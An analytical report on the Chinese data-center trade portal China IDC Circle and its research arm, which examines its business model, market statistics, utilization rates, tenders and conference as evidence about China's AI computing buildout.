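# China IDC Circle (中国IDC圈) and what it shows about China's AI computing buildout

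## Who runs China IDC Circle and how to read its vocabulary

China IDC Circle (中国IDC圈, also written IDCquan) is a Chinese-language trade portal about data centers, the buildings that house servers. A small media and research group in Beijing owns it. The portal matters to outsiders because data centers also house the chips that train and run AI models, and people disagree about how much AI computing capacity China has and how much of it does useful work. Reporters at a trade portal hear about projects early and from the people building them, but those people are also the portal's market, which is the main difficulty in using it as evidence.

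IDC here stands for internet data center, a facility that houses servers for paying customers, not for International Data Corporation, a research firm that dates from 1964, opened a Chinese branch in 1986 and has more than 1,100 analysts worldwide. The two organizations are easy to confuse because both sell research on Chinese technology and hold events in China. In October 2025 International Data Corporation (2025) announced awards for 17 companies, which it had presented at its tenth "IDC China CIO Summit" in Shanghai. China IDC Circle promotes the yearly China IDC industry conference (IDCC). In English, "IDC China" usually means the research firm and "China IDC" the data-center trade. A statistic credited only to "IDC" needs to be traced to its source before anyone relies on it.

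In Chinese regulation, IDC means a licensed business rather than a type of building. Zhong Lun's *A Legal Guide to the Internet Data Center Industry*, a handbook from a Chinese law firm, uses the definition in the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's 2015 telecom catalogue. An IDC business houses, maintains and configures customers' servers in its machine rooms, or rents out servers, storage space and bandwidth. The catalogue also includes some cloud services, which provide computing and storage on demand over the internet. Analysts' figures for the "IDC market" may therefore include cloud revenue or cover only the renting of space. A technology company that fills its own building with AI chips purely for its own models is not running an IDC business in this sense, however large the building is.

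### The owner and its brands

Zhongke Zhidao (Beijing) Technology owns China IDC Circle. Most of what the company has published about itself in English is at the end of a press release from Data Centre World Asia (2023), a trade fair in Singapore. The company dates its media brand to 2006 and its research and consulting department, KZ Consulting (科智咨询), to 2014. KZ Consulting's market figures circulate well beyond the portal. IDCNova is the company's international brand and the name of its English-language site. The release refers readers to China IDC Circle's website for information about IDCNova or the conference, and lists the portal's WeChat account among the company's channels, so the brands are openly one business.

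They also seem to share information. In 2023 the company credited its research to more than ten years of accumulated industry data and to its contacts up and down the supply chain. The research department was only nine years old at the time, so some of the data must have come from the media side or from somewhere else outside the department. A news item on the portal and a number from KZ Consulting may rest on the same contacts, so readers should be slow to count them as two sources when they agree.

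It is unclear who owns Zhongke Zhidao. Web searches turn up no shareholder list, company filing or revenue figure. A record of its shareholders presumably exists, because Chinese companies must register with the authorities. Without that record and a breakdown of revenue, an outside reader cannot tell whether an operator, an equipment maker or a state body holds a stake, or where the company's money comes from.

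### Who pays for the information

The company lists what it sells. Its media side offers news, "brand promotion", and conferences and exhibitions. Its research department offers market research, strategic consulting, and "technology assessment and certification". The company also lists a "Digital Infrastructure Global Buyer Platform", which, judging by its name, connects buyers with suppliers.

Hardly anyone outside the data-center industry would buy most of this. Zhong Lun's lawyers divide the industry into suppliers of land, buildings, power, cooling and fire protection; operators, including the three state telecom carriers, independent data-center companies and cloud providers; and final users, from internet companies to banks and government agencies. The suppliers and operators that a portal reports on are also the natural buyers of its promotion. China IDC Circle may well report on a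 company in the same month that KZ Consulting certifies that company's technology.

In its 2023 partnership with Data Centre World Asia, IDCNova promoted Chinese suppliers to foreign customers, which is a different job from reporting on whether the industry's data centers are full. The fair's organizers wanted more Chinese companies at the October edition in Singapore, and IDCNova agreed to pass the invitation to its network of local associations and trade organizations in China. More than 30 Chinese exhibitors had already signed up, in a show of over 200 suppliers, including the cooling equipment maker Envicool and the battery maker Shuangdeng. Zhejiang province had its own pavilion. Liu Yuan, a vice president of Zhongke Zhidao, said the arrangement would create opportunities for Chinese companies expanding into Southeast Asia. The partners announced no financial terms.

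Conferences blur the roles further. China IDC Circle listed tickets under its own name for its *IDCC2024-数字基础设施国际合作大会*, a one-day meeting in December 2024 on international cooperation in digital infrastructure. At the industry's March 2023 gathering, Kevin Sun, general manager of the data-center operator Chayora, was scheduled to give a keynote on sustainable data centers and site selection, subjects in which an operator has a commercial interest. A place on the program doesn't prove that a company paid for it, and no client list exists to show which companies pay Zhongke Zhidao or for what. The business model creates a clear conflict of interest, but showing that any particular coverage was bought would require separate evidence.

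The conflict of interest would probably distort the selection of news more than the individual facts. Companies pay to publicize openings, contracts and prizes, but not a second phase that was never built or a hall that is half empty. Adding up the announcements therefore gives a total that is too high, even if each one was accurate. Research has a related weakness, because an analyst who relies on operators for figures has a reason not to embarrass them.

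Research firms also have a reason to report bad news. Investors who buy a market study want to know about empty racks before they fund more of them, and a firm that keeps missing gluts will lose those clients. The business model isn't unique to China, since International Data Corporation also combines research with events and awards. Findings that are awkward for the industry, such as falling prices or vacant racks, deserve more weight because a source that earns its money from data centers has little to gain from exaggerating them.

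Under a heading about China's "thriving" data-center market, the 2023 release cites a forecast by the research firm Arizton that the market would grow 2.69% a year from 2022 to reach $34.03 billion by 2028. That implies a 2022 market of about $29 billion. Growth of under 3% a year is slow for almost any technology business, so the forecast is more useful than the word "thriving".

### Racks and standard racks

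A rack is the metal cabinet that holds servers. The number of cabinets is a poor measure of capacity because one may draw a few kilowatts while another, full of AI chips, draws many times that. Chinese authorities therefore count capacity in standard racks, each equal to 2.5 kilowatts of power according to Zhong Lun. A 40-kilowatt cabinet counts as 16 standard racks.

The official size classes use this unit. Guidance that several ministries issued in 2013 classifies a data center with at least 10,000 standard racks as "ultra-large", one with 3,000 to 10,000 as "large", and anything below that as small or medium. These thresholds correspond to 25 megawatts and 7.5 megawatts. Because 25 megawatts is modest by the standards of AI construction, "ultra-large" in a Chinese headline may describe a fairly ordinary site.

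The conversion also helps in checking published figures. Zhong Lun's guide repeats the consultancy CCID's claim that China had about 74,000 data centers in 2019, of which 12.7% were large or ultra-large. That would be some 9,400 sites with at least 3,000 standard racks each, or more than 28 million standard racks in total. They could draw about 70 gigawatts, roughly the output of 70 large nuclear reactors, so either the percentage measures something else or one of the inputs is wrong. The guide's footnote traces the figures to public remarks by CCID's president. Numbers often enter this industry's literature this way, when a careful publication reprints a figure from a speech.

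Even a correct rack count doesn't show what the racks contain. A rack of old web servers counts the same as a rack of new AI chips if both have the same power rating. The authorities use a different unit for computing capacity.

### EFLOPS and the missing number format

One EFLOPS is a billion billion (10^18) calculations per second. The official definition is in a plan that six Chinese government bodies issued in October 2023, available in English as CSET's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023). CSET is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. The ministries treat national computing capacity as a sum:

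total = general computing + intelligent computing + supercomputing

General computing runs on ordinary processors (CPUs) and handles work such as websites and databases. Intelligent computing runs on GPUs and other chips suited to AI. Supercomputing usually means large scientific calculations, though the plan's glossary lists the term without describing it.

A chip's speed depends on the number format, which is how many bits it uses for each number. Fewer bits give less precision and more speed. Scientific simulation often needs 64 bits, while AI training can use 16 or fewer. Nvidia rates its 2020 A100 chip at 19.5 trillion calculations per second in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and 312 trillion in a 16-bit mode for AI. One EFLOPS therefore equals about 51,000 A100s at 32 bits, or about 3,200 at 16 bits.

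The ministries' definition doesn't specify a number format, but it probably refers to 32-bit arithmetic. It equates 1 EFLOPS with roughly five Tianhe-2A supercomputers or 500,000 mainstream server processors. Tianhe-2A, a Chinese machine, has a theoretical peak of about 0.1 EFLOPS in the 64-bit format used for supercomputer rankings, so five of them would provide only half an EFLOPS. Such machines run about twice as fast in 32-bit arithmetic, which would bring the total to about 1 EFLOPS.

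That doesn't settle which format any particular total uses. The plan's target for 2025 was over 300 EFLOPS, with 35% of it intelligent computing, or about 105 EFLOPS. That equals 5.4 million A100 chips if the figure is 32-bit, but fewer than 340,000 if it is 16-bit. This range is too wide to support any policy conclusion about China's AI capacity. If the agencies add general computing in one format to intelligent computing in another, the total has no clear meaning. An EFLOPS figure without a format is best used for comparison with earlier figures from the same source, provided the source has not changed its method.

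EFLOPS totals are also theoretical because they normally come from multiplying the number of chips by each chip's rated peak. Real AI training runs well below peak, since chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. A chip's rated peak is also the same whether or not the chip has been installed.

### What counts as an intelligent computing center

An intelligent computing center (智算中心) is, loosely, a data center built around AI chips. The ministries' definition, in CSET's translation, is wider because it includes software and services. Under that definition, the center combines ordinary processors with AI chips and supplies the computing, data and algorithms that customers need to develop, train and run AI models.

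The definition requires "large-scale" resources but sets no minimum number of chips, so a city's center with a few hundred chips and a technology company's with tens of thousands could each count as one. The plan still set a target of 50 centers by 2025, which a local government could help meet without adding much computing. The number of centers is therefore very weak evidence of AI capacity.

### Announced, under construction, in operation, in use

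A project is announced when a company or government discloses a site, a budget or a planned capacity. It is under construction once building starts, and in operation once at least part of it has power and can take customers' machines. It is in use only to the extent that machines are installed and working. Years can pass between these stages, and many projects are built in phases, so one site may be at several stages at once.

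Published figures often combine data centers at different stages of development. CCID's count of 320 new data centers in Zhong Lun's guide includes both planned sites and sites under construction. Data Centre World Asia's 2023 release lists companies that had "already expanded" into Southeast Asia, but one example is a 168-megawatt data center that the Chinese operator GDS was still planning in Malaysia. At 2.5 kilowatts per standard rack, that is up to 67,200 racks, and the release doesn't show that any of them exist.

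The last stage is the hardest to measure. The usual Chinese indicator is 上架率, the share of installed racks that hold customers' equipment. CSET's translators render it as "availability rate", which an English reader could easily take to mean the opposite, the share still free. Correctly read, the policy shows that the ministries wanted stronger justification for new projects wherever the rate was below 50%, meaning more than half of the racks were empty. Planners in 2023 evidently thought this was true of some regions, perhaps including the western ones that the East Data West Computing program favors.

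Even rack utilization can overstate how heavily a site is used. A large customer may lease a whole building in advance and move its servers in over several years, so the operator reports the space as sold while many racks are empty. Installed servers may also sit idle. Chip utilization, the share of chips doing work at a given time, is a separate figure that operators have less reason to publish.

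Suppose a company announces an intelligent computing center of 10,000 standard racks, or 25 megawatts. It completes a first phase of 4,000 racks, and customers fill 2,000 of them with servers whose chips are busy 40% of the time. Rack utilization is then 50% of installed racks, or 20% of announced racks. If every rack holds the same number of chips, about 8% of the planned chips are working at any moment. A reporter could accurately describe the project as ultra-large, half full or mostly idle.

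## The market reports of KZ Consulting

KZ Consulting, the research arm of China IDC Circle's owner, sells market studies, so most of its work is behind a paywall. One exception is a sample of its report on Beijing and the surrounding area, dated April 2021, which covers revenue, racks, vacancy, prices and operators' market shares. The full report cost $10,000, and KZ Consulting barred buyers from quoting it in public.

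Anyone building data centers could afford that price. Wang (王) and Cui (崔) (2022), in *数字地产红海泛舟*, a study for the rating agency Lianhe, put the starting cost of a large data center at 90 million to 300 million yuan, more than a thousand times that price. But the price would have kept out most journalists and academics, and the ban on quotation discouraged open discussion among those who had paid. KZ Consulting's figures therefore tend to reach the public in other people's charts, without the definitions needed to check them.

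### Beijing in 2020

The Beijing figures are dated, but there are enough of them to check against each other. KZ Consulting valued the Beijing market at 26.98 billion yuan in 2020, or 27.1% of the national total, and counted 395,000 racks in the region. Among third-party operators (companies that rent space to customers and are not state telecom carriers), 21Vianet led with 18% of the market, followed by GDS with 15%.

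21Vianet's share looks plausible. In *IDC专题报告*, a report for the broker Guosen Securities, Xiong Li (熊莉) (2025) cites an estimate that the company had 10% of the national market for carrier-neutral data centers in 2023. 21Vianet has its headquarters in Beijing, so its share there is probably larger.

KZ Consulting's rack forecast does not match its stated growth rate. It expected the number of racks to grow from 395,000 to 565,000 in the three years to 2023 and described this as growth of 15% a year, but the increase works out at only 12.7%. Growth of 15% would have produced about 601,000 racks. The revenue forecast of 41.86 billion yuan is consistent with the stated "over 15%", since it implies growth of 15.8% a year. Perhaps someone applied the revenue growth rate to the racks by mistake. The difference of 36,000 racks is small compared with the uncertainty in any three-year forecast, but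 an investor deciding whether the area needs another building would want to know which figure KZ Consulting meant.

KZ Consulting's definition of a rack also matters. China had 4.01 million standard racks in 2020, according to *数据中心行业投资与价值洞察* (2024), an investor guide by Shoucheng (首程控股), Zhonglian Fund (中联基金) and Cushman & Wakefield (戴德梁行). Measured against that total, the Beijing region would have had under 10% of the country's racks but earned 27% of its revenue, which is hard to believe even allowing for Beijing's high prices.

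The mismatch mostly disappears if KZ Consulting was counting physical cabinets. In 2021, 48% of Chinese racks drew 4 to 6 kilowatts and another 34% drew 6 to 8, according to figures from the industry body CDCC cited in the investor guide. A cabinet of 5.5 kilowatts equals 2.2 standard racks, so 395,000 of them would equal 869,000 standard racks, or about 22% of the national total. Higher prices in the capital could account for the rest. This explanation is inferred from the arithmetic and assumes that the revenue and rack figures cover the same area. If it is right, dividing a KZ Consulting rack count by an official national one will understate Beijing's share by more than half.

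### What happened by 2023

KZ Consulting's own 2023 figures for Beijing don't appear to be public, so the two forecasts can't be checked directly. Together, though, they imply that revenue per rack would rise 8.5%, from about 68,300 yuan in 2020 to about 74,100 yuan in 2023, and that assumption can be tested.

KZ Consulting's numbers for Shanghai followed the same pattern. The property consultancy Knight Frank (莱坊), in *产业地产投资新热点* (2020), printed a KZ Consulting series in which Shanghai's revenue grew from 12.24 billion yuan in 2019 to a forecast 20.12 billion in 2022. It also printed an unsourced rack count, which rose from 187,000 to 274,000 over the same period. On these figures, revenue per rack would have risen by 12%.

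Revenue per rack rises only if operators fill more of their racks, charge more for them, or install racks that draw more power. By 2023, both utilization and prices had fallen. Shoucheng and partners show national rack utilization falling from 61% in 2020 to 58% in 2021 and 2022 and 56% in 2023, in a chart they credit to KZ Consulting and Cushman & Wakefield. They also report that prices in the biggest cities had been falling since 2020, with Shanghai's average down about 20% in three years. They blame a wave of investment after 2020, when the government was promoting "new infrastructure" and demand from cloud and internet companies was leveling off. Higher-powered racks could still have raised revenue enough to meet the forecasts, but they would have had to offset the declines in both utilization and prices.

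The utilization series is probably KZ Consulting's most valuable public contribution, because its finding that 44% of the country's racks are empty is bad news for the industry KZ serves. The series is credited jointly, so it is unclear which firm collected which data.

Company accounts give the series some support. Wang and Cui report that 21Vianet had filled 55.1% of its 82,600 racks in September 2022, close to the national average. GDS looks much healthier when measured by customer commitments rather than use. Xiong reports that in the third quarter of 2024 customers had committed to 92.7% of its floor area but were using only 74.4%.

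The same distinction explains an apparent contradiction within the investor guide. Shoucheng and partners give 2023 rates of 65–85% for northern China and 60–90% for the south, and in four of the five regions the low end of the range is above the national 56%. The national figure is rack utilization, while the regional figures are mostly signing rates, which measure contracts, and come from typical commercial projects. Reading the regional rates as utilization would make it seem that there was hardly any glut.

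Readers also can't infer much about Beijing from a national average. Wang and Cui found in 2022 that good sites in the big cities were often short of racks while outlying areas had too many. But *APPD Market Report Article* (2025), a note on Beijing by the property consultancy JLL, describes a saturated market in which average rack rents have declined. Internet and cloud companies make up 82% of demand there, so a few large customers have a lot of influence over prices.

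AI demand had already begun to raise utilization in 2024. In the third quarter of 2023, customers' equipment occupied 161 of the 290 megawatts in 21Vianet's wholesale business, which leases large blocks of capacity. A year later it occupied 279 of 358 megawatts, according to Xiong, so utilization rose from 56% to 78% even as the company added capacity. About 90% of the new orders were for AI. One company's wholesale sites don't represent the whole country, but the 56% in KZ Consulting's series is a figure for the end of 2023 and should not be read as a description of China today.

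### Five sizes for one market

If 26.98 billion yuan was 27.1% of the national market in 2020, the whole market was worth about 99.6 billion yuan. Other published totals are much larger. Shoucheng and partners credit their series to CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, and to the data firm Askci. Knight Frank credits its national series to the ministry. *China's data center services market grows 12.7% in 2022* (Yan, 2023) gives International Data Corporation's figure, and Xiong uses a total from Zhongtou, a Chinese research institute. The table gives all five in billions of yuan.

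| Estimate | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KZ Consulting, implied by Beijing's share | – | 99.6 | – | – | – |
| International Data Corporation, from Yan | – | – | 114.8 (implied) | 129.4 | – |
| CAICT and Askci, from Shoucheng and partners | 87.8 | 116.8 | 150.0 | 190.0 | 240.7 |
| Industry ministry, from Knight Frank | 158.5 (estimate) | 204.0 (forecast) | – | – | – |
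| Zhongtou, from Xiong | – | – | – | 318.7 (implied) | 363.6 |

KZ Consulting's implied total fits International Data Corporation's figures best. Growth from KZ Consulting's 99.6 billion yuan in 2020 to International Data Corporation's 114.8 billion in 2021 would be 15%, an ordinary rate for the period. CAICT's figure for 2020 is only 17% above KZ Consulting's, but its figure for 2022 is 47% above International Data Corporation's.

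Different definitions probably explain much of this, and rents allow a rough check. China had 6.5 million standard racks in 2022, equal to 16.25 gigawatts, and about 58% of them held equipment. A year later, typical monthly prices, including electricity, ranged from 680 yuan per kilowatt in the west to 1,500 in the south. If every filled rack had earned the top price, rent would have totaled about 170 billion yuan, short of the CAICT series' 190 billion. International Data Corporation's 129 billion would require an average price of about 1,140 yuan, well within that range. The CAICT series therefore very likely includes other revenue, such as bandwidth or cloud services, while the smaller total could be mostly rent. This check applies 2023 prices to 2022 racks and treats every filled rack as rented, although internet companies own some for their own use. Excluding those racks would make CAICT's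 total even harder to explain by rent alone.

Knight Frank's series must be broader still, probably because it includes cloud computing. Its report treats cloud services as one of four kinds of data-center business. It also values the world market at 625 billion yuan in 2018, whereas CAICT's figure for 2021, quoted by Wang and Cui, is $67.9 billion, or roughly 440 billion yuan. The market was growing every year, so it can't have been larger in 2018 than in 2021, and the two series must measure different things. This isn't proof, because the charts don't specify what they include.

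Knight Frank names KZ Consulting as the source of its Shanghai revenue series only, so the credits don't show whether its large national figures also came from China IDC Circle. Either way, the national series is inconsistent with KZ Consulting's regional figures. Dividing Beijing's 26.98 billion yuan by Knight Frank's national total for 2020 gives a share of 13%, half of what KZ Consulting reported.

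Differences in definition don't explain all of the disagreement. In the CAICT and Askci series, revenue grows by 26.7% in 2022, 26.7% in 2023 and 26.6% in the 2024 forecast. Revenue rose from 150 in 2021 to 190 in 2022, and repeating that growth rate gives exactly the printed figures for 2023 (240.7) and 2024 (304.8). The chart marks only 2024 as a forecast, but the 2023 figure is almost certainly also an extrapolation from those two round numbers. It therefore isn't evidence that the market kept growing at that pace through the glut. International Data Corporation put growth in 2022 at only 12.7%.

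Other reports also contain slips like KZ Consulting's over rack growth. On its closing page, Knight Frank forecasts data-center revenue of 1.15 trillion yuan in 2020, more than five times the figure in its own chart. Xiong gives annual growth of 8.83% for a forecast that works out at 8.38%, apparently because two digits were swapped. The Beijing report is fairly careful by comparison, and its revenue figures at least agree with one another.

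### Counting intelligent computing centers

Figures for the AI part of the market are even further apart. The reporter Gu Yekai (谷业凯) cited an estimate by International Data Corporation and the server maker Inspur that China's AI computing market grew 86.9% in 2024 to $19 billion, which implies about $10 billion, or 73 billion yuan, in 2023. Shoucheng and partners say the "intelligent computing" market passed 500 billion yuan in 2023, about seven times as much, though they also credit International Data Corporation and Inspur, along with the research firm iResearch.

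By the end of 2024, KZ Consulting had counted more than 500 intelligent computing centers in operation or under construction. Xiong used this figure to argue that construction was accelerating and demand was broad. The figure indicates how many cities and companies had joined the buildout, but it is not evidence of demand.

The total is also ten times the ministries' target of 50 by 2025, probably partly because construction exceeded the plan and partly because KZ Consulting uses a looser definition than the planners did. Xiong doesn't separate finished sites from unfinished ones or give a minimum size.

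Xiong cites International Data Corporation for the scale of the larger centers that local governments were building, which ranged from 300 to 1,000 PFLOPS (1 EFLOPS) in 16-bit arithmetic. That is the rated capacity of about 960 to 3,200 A100 chips.

Converting old data centers into intelligent computing centers further complicates the count. *北京市存量数据中心优化工作方案*, a plan for 2024 to 2027 from Beijing's Bureau of Economy and Information Technology (北京市经济和信息化局), describes the city's existing data centers as old, small and scattered. It offers operators money for energy-saving upgrades or support for turning a site into an intelligent computing center. The plan covers sites that use as little as 5 million kilowatt-hours a year, an average draw of about 570 kilowatts. A converted site of that size would add one to a national count of intelligent computing centers, and KZ Consulting may already have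 included the site's racks in the 395,000 it found around Beijing in 2020.

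## News coverage and the annual conference

China IDC Circle's Chinese news articles are hard for outsiders to find. Web searches for its 2025 and 2026 coverage of intelligent computing centers, tenders and construction starts turn up ticket listings for its events, but none of the articles. This may be partly because Chinese trade media publish heavily on WeChat, whose posts most search engines don't index. Outsiders therefore can't currently check how often the portal's reporters return to a project after its opening ceremony, which would be the best test of their reporting.

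IDCNova, the owner's English site, is easier to find but carries little about China. Almost all the stories in its January 2026 news list were about other countries. In 2022 the list still included Chinese stories, on topics such as market regulation and data-center clusters in the western province of Qinghai.

TMTPost's *今年前7个月数据中心亿元中标大单超158个，呈现八大趋势* (2026) reports more than 158 public tender awards worth over 100 million yuan each for Chinese data centers between January and July 2026, an average of more than 22 a month. Reporters at the technology outlet 数智前线 found them by searching government procurement sites and company databases. Both the number of projects and their total value were up by over 18% on the same months of 2025. An English-only reader following China through IDCNova's January list would probably have missed about twenty large contracts that month.

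A contract award is better evidence than an announcement because a buyer has chosen a supplier and agreed on a price, but it still comes before the work. One center may also need separate contracts for its building, cooling and servers, so 158 awards could mean far fewer than 158 centers. A count like this one can also miss much of what the big internet companies spend, because private companies generally don't have to buy through public tenders. The reporters called their count incomplete.

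Local governments account for some of the volume. Huxiu's *全国500座智算中心* (2026) reports 458 tenders related to intelligent computing centers in 2024 and describes them spreading to small places. Dong'e, a county in Shandong, once planned a 1.5-billion-yuan center.

### A groundbreaking in Taizhou

A typical construction report in the official news can establish that work has begun and what is planned. In May 2026 the Jiangsu Provincial Government's *One-Billion-Yuan AI Computing Center Project Launched in Taizhou* (2026) reported that the state carrier China Mobile had broken ground on a site of about 13,200 square meters in an industrial park. The center "will house over one thousand high-performance servers" and meet Class A standards, the top Chinese grade for reliability. The headline's "launched" could easily mislead someone skimming a list of projects, because in May the center was still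 only a building site.

The budget and the server count are hard to reconcile. One billion yuan for a thousand servers is at most 1 million yuan each, including the building. Nvidia introduced its server with eight A100 chips in 2020 at $199,000, or about 1.4 million yuan. At that price, China Mobile couldn't buy a thousand of them with its whole budget. It may be planning to use cheaper chips, or to install many ordinary servers alongside the AI ones, or the billion yuan may leave out some of the equipment. These possibilities imply different amounts of AI computing.

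If China Mobile installed a thousand machines like Nvidia's, which is a generous assumption, they would hold 8,000 chips with a rated capacity of about 2.5 EFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic. Each machine draws up to 6.5 kilowatts, so they would need up to 6.5 megawatts, equal to 2,600 standard racks. That is below the official threshold of 3,000 racks for a "large" data center. Newer eight-chip servers draw 10 kilowatts or more, which would make the site "large" but still far from "ultra-large".

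For comparison, the research institute Epoch AI tracks a Huawei site at Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, in its *satellite explorer*. It estimates that the site has 170 megawatts of computing equipment, or 68,000 standard racks, with computing capacity equal to that of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, the generation after the A100. It estimates the cost at $6.4 billion, about 45 times the Taizhou budget, but a news list gives each project one headline.

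Epoch AI also uses satellite images, which can provide evidence that a groundbreaking report can't. In August 2026, its analysts judged that Building 5 in Horinger's south zone was operating, because the structure was complete and some of the cooling-tower fans showed colored smears. Satellites often record different colors a moment apart, so a moving fan leaves these smears. Building 6 was still under construction, and work on Building 3 in the west zone had not started.

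Construction news doesn't show how many of a data center's chips are working. According to Huxiu, China has more than 500 intelligent computing centers in operation and nearly 400 planned or under construction, but on average only about 30% of their computing power is in use. Contract awards were growing in the same year, so tenders and groundbreakings can continue steadily while a lot of equipment sits idle.

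### Who runs the conference

The China IDC industry conference is the trade's annual meeting, usually held in Beijing in December. BTW Media, an outlet that covers internet infrastructure, names the Data Center Committee of the China Communications Industry Association, a trade body, as the host of the 2023 edition. China IDC Circle promotes the conference and sells tickets. IDCNova, the international brand of China IDC Circle's owner, has a more visible role in the forum for foreign guests. BTW Media's *Tech leaders gather at Digital Infrastructure International Cooperation Conference in Beijing* names it as the forum's host. Chinese events commonly have an association as the official host and a company that does much of the organizing, but it is unclear how the two divide the work or the income here.

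The organizer's pages give different years for the start of the conference. The 2023 edition was the 18th and the 2024 edition the 19th, so the first would have been in 2006 if the organizers held one edition for each year and never renumbered them. The company also dates its media brand to 2006.

Attendance is also uncertain. BTW Media reported nearly 1,000 guests on site over three days in December 2023, and nearly 100,000 people watching online. For the conference of 19–20 December 2024, a listing on the ticketing site Huodongxing gave an expected attendance of nearly 20,000 people from the industry. Attendance is unlikely to have grown twentyfold in a year, so the larger number may include exhibition visitors or online viewers, or the forecast may just have been optimistic. Comparing reported figures across years is a better way to judge the industry's mood than relying on forecasts.

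### What the conference publishes

In 2023 the organizers released two white papers, two technical standards and a market report. The first white paper, on "high-quality development" of the computing industry, covers six themes: security and control, low carbon emissions, interconnection, variety of computing, integration with AI, and shared benefits. These are close to the government's priorities, so the paper is probably a better guide to what companies think officials want to hear than to the state of the industry. The second white paper proposes planning computing, electricity and heat together, so that data centers can use more renewable power, recover waste heat and cut running costs.

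The standards are more informative because they address specific problems that engineers face. One gives guidance on simulating temperatures inside a data center, which lets designers adjust the air conditioning before servers overheat. The other sets requirements and tests for the fluorocarbon liquids used in immersion cooling, where servers are submerged in fluid that doesn't conduct electricity. An industry has little need for a common test until buyers are comparing rival products. The second standard therefore suggests that at least some operators were seriously considering immersion cooling by 2023, though it doesn't show how many later installed it.

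The market report put China's liquid-cooling data-center market at 15.4 billion yuan in 2023, up 53.2%, which implies about 10 billion yuan in 2022. BTW Media presents the 2023 figure as an expectation, but the conference took place in mid-December, when the year was almost over. The growth is believable because AI chips packed closely together give off more heat than air can easily carry away. The market's size is harder to use because BTW Media doesn't explain what the report counted. The figure could cover only pumps, pipes and fluid, or it could include the servers being cooled, which cost far more. BTW Media also doesn't say who wrote the report.

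The report also forecast that the growth of liquid cooling would depend on how quickly the supply chain matured. This is an admission, at an event where suppliers come to sell, that the products were not yet easy to buy and combine. It is consistent with the publication of a standard for cooling fluids at the same conference. The conference is a good source on what is holding back a technology, since the people attending deal with those problems themselves.

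Its background statistics need more care. BTW Media's description of the fluid standard repeats a claim that data centers "will account for" 3% of China's electricity consumption in 2021. The future tense, in an article about an event in December 2023, suggests that somebody copied an old forecast. The number also looks too high. China used about 8.3 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2021, and 3% of that is an average draw of roughly 28 gigawatts. A year later, the rated power of all the country's standard racks was 16.25 gigawatts. Even if every rack had been full and running at rated power, and cooling and other losses had added 50%, the total would have been about 24 gigawatts. With 58% of the racks occupied, it would have been about 14 gigawatts, half the claimed level. Perhaps the 3% includes telecom equipment or server rooms that the official count leaves out.

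For 2024, the association planned to write a white paper on intelligent computing with local governments, universities and companies. Local governments commission many intelligent computing centers, so they know a lot about them but have a conflict of interest in any assessment of whether the centers have customers.

### From cooling to expansion abroad

By 2025 overseas business had a prominent place on the program. That year's conference took place on 10–11 December at the Shougang International Convention Center in Beijing, alongside an exhibition of digital infrastructure technology. LIASAIL, which rents out servers and network connections around the world, was one of the exhibitors, and its *Event Recap* (2025) describes how the event works from an exhibitor's perspective.

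LIASAIL had almost every role a company could have at the conference. It exhibited with the telecom company PCCW Global. Two of its directors gave a talk on positioning the company as a "Global Full-Stack AI Compute Service Operator", and its founder joined a roundtable. The organizing committee and a group of industry experts then gave it an "Excellence in Overseas Expansion Award". LIASAIL later wrote that the award validated its position, which it described with the same phrase it had used in the talk.

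The award may have been deserved, but LIASAIL's account gives no judging criteria and no number of chips, customers or sites. A reader learns that the organizers wanted to honor overseas expansion, but very little about how much LIASAIL had expanded abroad. Someone who later saw the prize in a company profile might take it for an independent assessment.

The subjects of the talks are better evidence than the prize. LIASAIL's speakers described slow network connections, complicated regulation and computing capacity that is unevenly spread between countries. The roundtable discussed the difficulty of scheduling work across regions and the gap between the services Chinese companies can get at home and abroad. Companies have some reason to exaggerate problems they sell solutions to, but these problems match where money is going. Huxiu puts total investment in computing in the Malaysian state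 of Johor at $49 billion, a third of it Chinese-backed, including more than $2.1 billion from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

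## Official counts and reports of idle AI data centers

While some Chinese companies build computing capacity in Malaysia, the government wants more domestic capacity to move inland. It launched a program for this, East Data West Computing (东数西算), in 2022. Most customers are in the east, where land and electricity are expensive, while the west has space, cool air and plenty of wind and solar power. Under the program, the government named eight regions as national computing hubs and chose ten clusters within them where large data centers should go. Three of the hubs are in the east: the Beijing area, the Yangtze River Delta around Shanghai, and the part of Guangdong near Hong Kong and Macao. The others are Chengdu–Chongqing, Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia.

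Distance adds delay because light in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond. A round trip between Shanghai and a data center 1,500 kilometers away takes at least 15 milliseconds, plus time in routers. That delay is acceptable for most AI work. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告（2025年）* (2025) gives typical limits of about 50 milliseconds for text chat and 200 for generating images, and puts the delay between hubs at roughly 20. Training a model is even less sensitive to delay because no user is waiting. Streaming a video game is harder because it usually needs a delay below 20 milliseconds, according to CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告（2026年）* (2026).

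### Hohhot and Qingyang

Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, is only about 400 kilometers from Beijing, so delay is a small problem there. In June, Lian (2026) put the city's computing capacity at over 125,000 PFLOPS, with 96% of it for AI. Nvidia rates its H100 chip at about 0.99 PFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic. If Hohhot's figure uses that format, the AI part equals about 121,000 H100s. This is believable, because Epoch AI estimates that the Huawei site in Horinger, a county Hohhot administers, has the equivalent of 81,000.

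Epoch AI's figures for that site also suggest that cheap power matters less than keeping the chips in use. For each H100 equivalent of computing, the site costs about $79,000 and needs 2.1 kilowatts. If western electricity is 0.3 yuan per kilowatt-hour cheaper than eastern, the owner saves about $790 a year per H100 equivalent. If everything lasts five years, each H100 equivalent loses almost $16,000 of value a year, so about 18 idle days a year cancel the saving.

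Hohhot also subsidizes demand. Lian reports a yearly budget of 128 million yuan for the industry, including 50 million for "computing vouchers", which in Chinese cities usually pay part of a customer's bill. That could help some startups, but it is far too little to fill the city's data centers, given that the Huawei site has an estimated cost of roughly 45 billion yuan.

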